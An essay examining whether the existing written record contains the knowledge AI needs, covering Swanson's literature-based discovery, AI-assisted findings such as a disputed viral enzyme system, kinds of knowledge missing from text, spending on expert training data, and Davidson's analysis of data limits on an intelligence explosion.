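Outside mathematics, published papers can still imply findings that nobody has noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called these "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. For example, one paper might show that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If no one has read both, no one knows that A might affect C.

His best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold and cut off the blood supply. Swanson put the argument together from two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other:

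1. Papers on Raynaud's disease reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped together easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily.
2. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner, reduced the clumping of platelets and relaxed blood vessels.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

Swanson had no laboratory or patients, but in 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 people with Raynaud's. Among those with the primary form, which isn't caused by another disease, 5 of 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when exposed to cold, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't improve. The trial supports Swanson's idea only weakly, since a difference of a few patients could be due to chance.

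The hard part of automating Swanson's method is picking the few links worth a trial. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, and almost all the links between them are worthless. Papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's disease both discuss blood, but so do papers on thousands of other subjects. Language models may be much better at picking out the useful links than older programs that matched keywords.

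Language models are good at finding papers that experts have missed. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. The announcement was embarrassing, but the episode illustrates Swanson's point well because the answers were already public.

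A closer successor is Robin, a system the research organisation FutureHouse described in 2025. Robin's agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested treating it with ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. People then tested the drug on cells in a dish, and it had the effect Robin had predicted. Nobody knows yet whether it helps patients, and finding out will require testing it on patients, not just more reading.

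### When several explanations fit the same records

A correct proof settles a mathematical question, but an argument like Swanson's leaves a hypothesis that may be false. Often several hypotheses fit the existing evidence equally well. Suppose medical records show that people with a certain illness have low vitamin D. The shortage might cause the illness, or the illness might keep people indoors, out of the sun. Bayes' rule says how much the records D should change the odds between two such hypotheses:

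odds after seeing D = odds before × P(D | first hypothesis) / P(D | second hypothesis)

If the records are equally probable under both hypotheses, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The data processing inequality matters here because no amount of computing can change that fraction, but a trial that gives vitamin D to half the patients can.

Real records are rarely this perfectly balanced, but they are often noisy enough to mislead. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin. Researchers have spent a decade looking for ways to predict which patients it will help, and small differences in study design have led to completely different conclusions.

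Better reasoning can still reduce the number of experiments needed. If 1,000 hypotheses fit the existing data equally well, a scientist who tests them one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten experiments are enough. An AI that designed experiments this well would greatly speed up science, though it would still need a laboratory to run them.

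### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents searched databases of gene sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* says that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern was somewhat like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Earlier research had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claimed the pattern beside it as the new finding.

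Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group made the key finding more than a year earlier but hadn't published it. He had regularly used Claude for his work and shared the findings with it, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

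According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his group analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. Two groups could easily notice the same pattern in the same data, so a leak isn't necessary to explain why their findings match. No public evidence shows that Mestre's findings reached Anthropic's agents, but outsiders can't rule out a leak because they can't check what went into Claude's training.

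If the agents worked independently, this is a good example of an AI finding something in existing data that almost everyone had overlooked, but it shows much less if they had help from Mestre's drafts. Either way, the agents found a pattern and not an explanation of it. The sequences alone haven't shown whether the system edits DNA, protects the virus from its rivals or does something else. Anthropic's scientists have started laboratory work but don't yet know the answer.

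## What the written record leaves out

Knowledge can be missing from the written record for at least four reasons: people can't put it into words, it applies only to one place or moment, its owners keep it private, or nobody has found it out. To get it, an AI would have to practise, ask someone on the spot, get permission or run an experiment, respectively. The enzyme system is an example of the fourth kind, because nobody has yet observed what it does. The first part of the strong claim, that the knowledge that matters is already in the record, is false for any task that needs such missing knowledge.

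### Skills that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can use but can't fully state. His best-known example, from 1958, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and memorising it doesn't help anyone learn to ride.

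A robot's control program, however, could measure the lean and the speed and calculate the turn. Knowledge that is tacit for people may still be in the written record in a form a machine can use.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that published papers can be insufficient even for experts. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. No laboratory succeeded without contact with people who had a working laser. For example, the length of certain electrical leads mattered, and a visitor could get it right by copying another laboratory's layout without knowing why it worked.

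Anyone who had noticed the leads could have described them in a sentence, so this was partly knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. An AI with enough knowledge of physics might have identified the leads as a possible problem, because long leads slow down rapid changes in current. But it would have identified many other possible problems too, and would have needed a laser to test which ones were real.

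David Hugh-Jones points out in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) that text can convey some tacit knowledge. For example, someone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture. But little is known about how well such knowledge carries over from one job to another, or even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol.

Reed argues that most writing about work describes the work without recording how anyone did it. Programming is the main exception, because public code is the work itself. There is no similar archive of negotiations or fundraising meetings. He compares training a model on ordinary text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also says that Claude writes persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

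Negotiation is a better example of knowledge missing from the written record than the card game Dominion. An AI could practise Dominion against itself, because the rules are public, but to practise negotiation it needs someone who behaves like a real negotiator.

### Local and passing facts

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy uses. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. Knowing which ship has space this week is valuable only until that ship sails.

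Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* applies Hayek's argument to AI. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks wouldn't become superhuman by reading 180 more, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. Similarly, an AI that learned efficiently from public text would still lack what individuals and companies know about their own circumstances.

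Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem in image recognition. Patel thinks the researcher missed the difficulty, because the answer depends on how that laboratory prepares its slides, and it isn't worth building a training program for every small task in every laboratory.

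Few people would call such facts "essential human knowledge", so their absence barely weakens the strong claim as worded. Each one may also take very little data to learn, but an AI would have to learn them again in every workplace and keep learning as they changed.

### Private records

Some knowledge is recorded, but only its owners can read it. Mestre's unpublished research on the enzyme system is one example. Companies also hold customer histories, failed designs and maintenance logs that they have good reasons not to share.

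A company that sells its data may help an AI company serve its competitors, a problem Davidson considers in his September 2026 essay for Forethought. He thinks many owners would sell at a high enough price, since an AI could use the data across the whole economy. Others could insist that the AI trained on their data work only for them. Learning would then be slower, because nobody would pool data from different companies.

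Even when everyone could gain from sharing data, they might not agree to do it. Forethought gives an example with three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry and make $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if they share equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company owns the scarce resource and takes $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, down from $2. So no pair wants to sell alone, and any company can make $4 instead of $3 by holding out while the others sell.

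Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and he expects competition to wear down most refusals once one company in an industry has adopted AI. Developers would still have to acquire private records, so the strong claim that they need no more data would fail, even though those records can fairly be counted as part of humanity's record.

### Facts nobody has observed

Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb, according to Understanding AI. Better theory could have shortened the list, but no library at the time had data on how long each material would last.

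Reed also borrows a more ambitious argument from Hayek, that some facts don't exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a new product when they see it in a shop. He concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI couldn't simulate the missing data, because the data depends on preferences that nobody has revealed yet. This is probably too strong as a general rule, since companies make useful forecasts of people's choices from their past ones. But a forecast about a new product can be badly wrong, and the company will only find out by launching it.

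### What AI companies pay for

AI companies spend a lot on knowledge their models haven't picked up from the web. According to press reports cited by Forethought, OpenAI's Project Mercury paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Finished spreadsheets are easy to find, but few records show the steps a banker takes to build one. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

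Developers also buy training environments, simulated tasks that a model attempts repeatedly while a program scores the results. Mechanize, a start-up that builds them, has described an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single observed weakness in a leading model. In February, a manager at the data company Scale AI said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). He added that models trained this way generalise somewhat, but with "fundamental limitations".

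Total spending is uncertain. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026), from the news site Transformer, says that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute. Mercor, a marketplace for expert trainers, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by the middle of 2026. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 13 million hours of expert work, or 6,700 working years. The real number of expert hours is lower, because Mercor keeps a share and, as Forethought notes, such revenue can also include less skilled work and customers outside the leading AI companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That estimate doesn't separate environments from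 other data.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI after eight months, says that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. He expects AI labs to spend more than $100 billion collecting data in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He now sells such data, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat.

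This spending shows that current models lack useful skills, but not that the written record lacks the knowledge behind those skills. Textbooks explain financial modeling in detail, and a better learning algorithm might need nothing else. Patel argues that the spending is evidence against models soon being able to learn on the job, because there would then be little point in paying to teach them Excel beforehand. He partly accepts the counterargument that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

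### Whether the experts or the designers made the difference

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave a different account of these purchases in an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. He thinks training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI now does much of the building. He guessed that removing the last two doublings of expert data, which would leave a quarter of it, wouldn't make a huge difference. He also guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

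Patel replied that a small share of spending can still be essential. Oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He also cited a press report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. He said it would have been very hard to make GPT-3.5 good at programming without human experts.

Both views could be right, since the first examples from experts may have been indispensable even if the latest ones add little. Greenblatt suggested comparing two ways of training a model after pre-training, one using current methods with hardly any expert help and the other using 2024 methods with a great many experts. He predicts that the current methods would do quite well. If an AI helped run that version, however, the comparison would be complicated by what the AI had already learned from experts during its own training.

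Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. His company needs people who are very good at tricking AI systems with hidden instructions, and the supply of them is limited. He has an interest in saying so, but he also knows the work first-hand.

Whether better algorithms can substitute for new data may depend on the subject. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* summarises a talk by Shuchao Bi, a former OpenAI researcher now at Meta, who said that AI can learn efficiently by trial and error wherever a perfect simulator exists. In programming, a test suite can show whether an answer works, so knowing which environments to build may be enough. Biology and experimental physics have no such simulator, so someone has to supply the missing observations.

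Greenblatt doesn't claim the record contains everything either. He expects an advanced AI at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to become a good engineer by learning there, much as current models learn a task from their prompts. As evidence, he says a leading model can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person can after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. These are his impressions, and code is an unusually favourable case because the files contain nearly everything the model needs.

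### Davidson's three kinds of data

Davidson's essay for Forethought asks whether a lack of data could stop a software intelligence explosion. He separates three things that "more data" can mean:

| Kind | Example | Davidson's view of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more examples like the existing ones | More programming environments of the same difficulty | Not a serious obstacle |
| Quality: better examples of the same skills | Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems | Harder to improve above the best human work |
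| Coverage: examples of missing skills and facts | How to operate machines in a factory | New research methods arrive without human writing about them |

He concedes that data could significantly delay the start of an explosion. AI first has to match human researchers, and there is far less data on good research judgement than on code. If models keep generalising poorly, developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research.

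Davidson thinks the quantity of data matters little once the intelligence explosion has started, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. With a roughly fixed supply of compute, they couldn't train on vastly more data anyway.

Data quality is harder to dismiss because people can only supply examples up to a certain quality. Beyond that, AI has to create better ones. It can spend longer thinking about each example, which takes more compute, or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Experts already set such problems when they build an environment around a task they can't solve themselves.

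Davidson describes a gap in the written record that affects AI research itself. Models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will at first be only a few papers about it, also written by AI. A model that needs many varied examples may understand the new method worse than the old one, so it could fall behind human researchers again just after overtaking them. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers can respond by generating a large body of examples or by passing over promising methods that are too unfamiliar, but either choice slows progress. The problem disappears once AI can learn a new method from as little material as a person needs.

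### Whether progress would still accelerate

Davidson concludes that these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but it would still accelerate, because each obstacle slows every stage by about the same proportion. In his illustration, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If missing data makes both steps 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

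The arithmetic is right, but it depends on how much the slowdown grows between steps:

| Case | First step | Second step | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 months | 1 month | Yes |
| Both steps 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 1.5 months | Yes |
| First step 1.5 times as long, second 4.5 times | 6 months | 4.5 months | Yes, but much less |
| First step 1.5 times as long, second 6 times | 6 months | 6 months | No |

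With Davidson's numbers, the slowdown would have to become four times as large before acceleration stopped. This wide margin comes from assuming such a fast second step. If the steps would otherwise take 4 and 3 months, slowdowns of 1.5 and 2 times are enough to make both last 6 months.

Teaching AI new methods may become harder over time. A second new method may build on the first, so AI would have to learn two unfamiliar things instead of one. Human experts would also find it harder to notice mistakes in training examples as those examples went further beyond their own ability. But better AI should write better examples, and the paradigm tax falls as learning becomes more efficient. Davidson has good reasons to think the difficulty might stay level or fall, but no measurements.

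Davidson also considers a version in which data quality gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-level ceiling. Past progress would then already include a growing slowdown. Above the ceiling that slowdown would disappear, so the intelligence explosion would accelerate faster than forecasts imply. This holds only if the difficulty stops rising at human level, and it might just as easily keep rising. Davidson prefers the version with a single slowdown, and would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

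A reader commenting on the Forethought essay points out that good researchers need judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and have to keep updating it as the field changes. The commenter thinks an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI can learn this judgement from about as few examples as a person needs. In that case, efficient learning would have to come before the explosion, whereas Davidson expects the explosion to produce it. Patel had similarly found it implausible in 2025 that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give it to AI.

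Davidson's best answer is that AI has other advantages. It can run as many copies, test ideas constantly and think about each one for a long time, while people continue to do the parts of the research that have little data. That could be enough to match human researchers without learning as efficiently as they do. It's less clear that it would be enough to keep progress accelerating once the field has moved beyond what people understand.

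### Gathering the missing knowledge on the job

If AI became an efficient learner, Davidson thinks it could quickly collect most of what it lacked. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for 4 months, which would give about 300 years of experience. This relies on his argument that a good learning algorithm would transfer to new kinds of work. Where a role is unique, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does it. He guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

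The cost wouldn't be prohibitive. Recording 1,000 people working full time for 4 months at $150 an hour would cost about $100 million. Doing this for each of the roughly 870 occupations in the US government's classification would cost about $87 billion, close to Ho's forecast. The cost could be lower, since most people earn far less than $150 an hour and could do their ordinary work while being recorded.

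Time limits what recordings can capture more than money does. Observing a thousand people for 4 months doesn't provide the same evidence as observing one person for 40 years. Four months of recordings wouldn't show whether a bridge design lasted, whether a manager's new employees turned out well after five years, or what happened to patients in old age. Ho makes the related point in The Decoder that a recording of an expert's good decision doesn't show what the alternatives would have led to.

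Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work, the first round of data probably wouldn't be good enough, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use it. He expects such delays to add several years. McIntyre says recordings like these are too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson assumes an AI that can learn from messy data as people do, so McIntyre's objection applies only if nobody builds one.

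Local knowledge would probably be the easiest to gather by recording people at work, and an AI might also learn some tacit skills if it could practise as well as watch. Private records would still need their owners' consent. Recordings can't reveal a fact that none of the workers has discovered, and some experiments take a long time however good the learner is. According to Transformer, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

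Davidson accepts that even an efficient learner needs new data, and disagrees with Reed only about how much and how long it would take to collect. A defender of the strong claim could instead make the weaker claim that the record is enough to build an AI that can learn the rest, but developers would still need new data to make that AI useful in most jobs.
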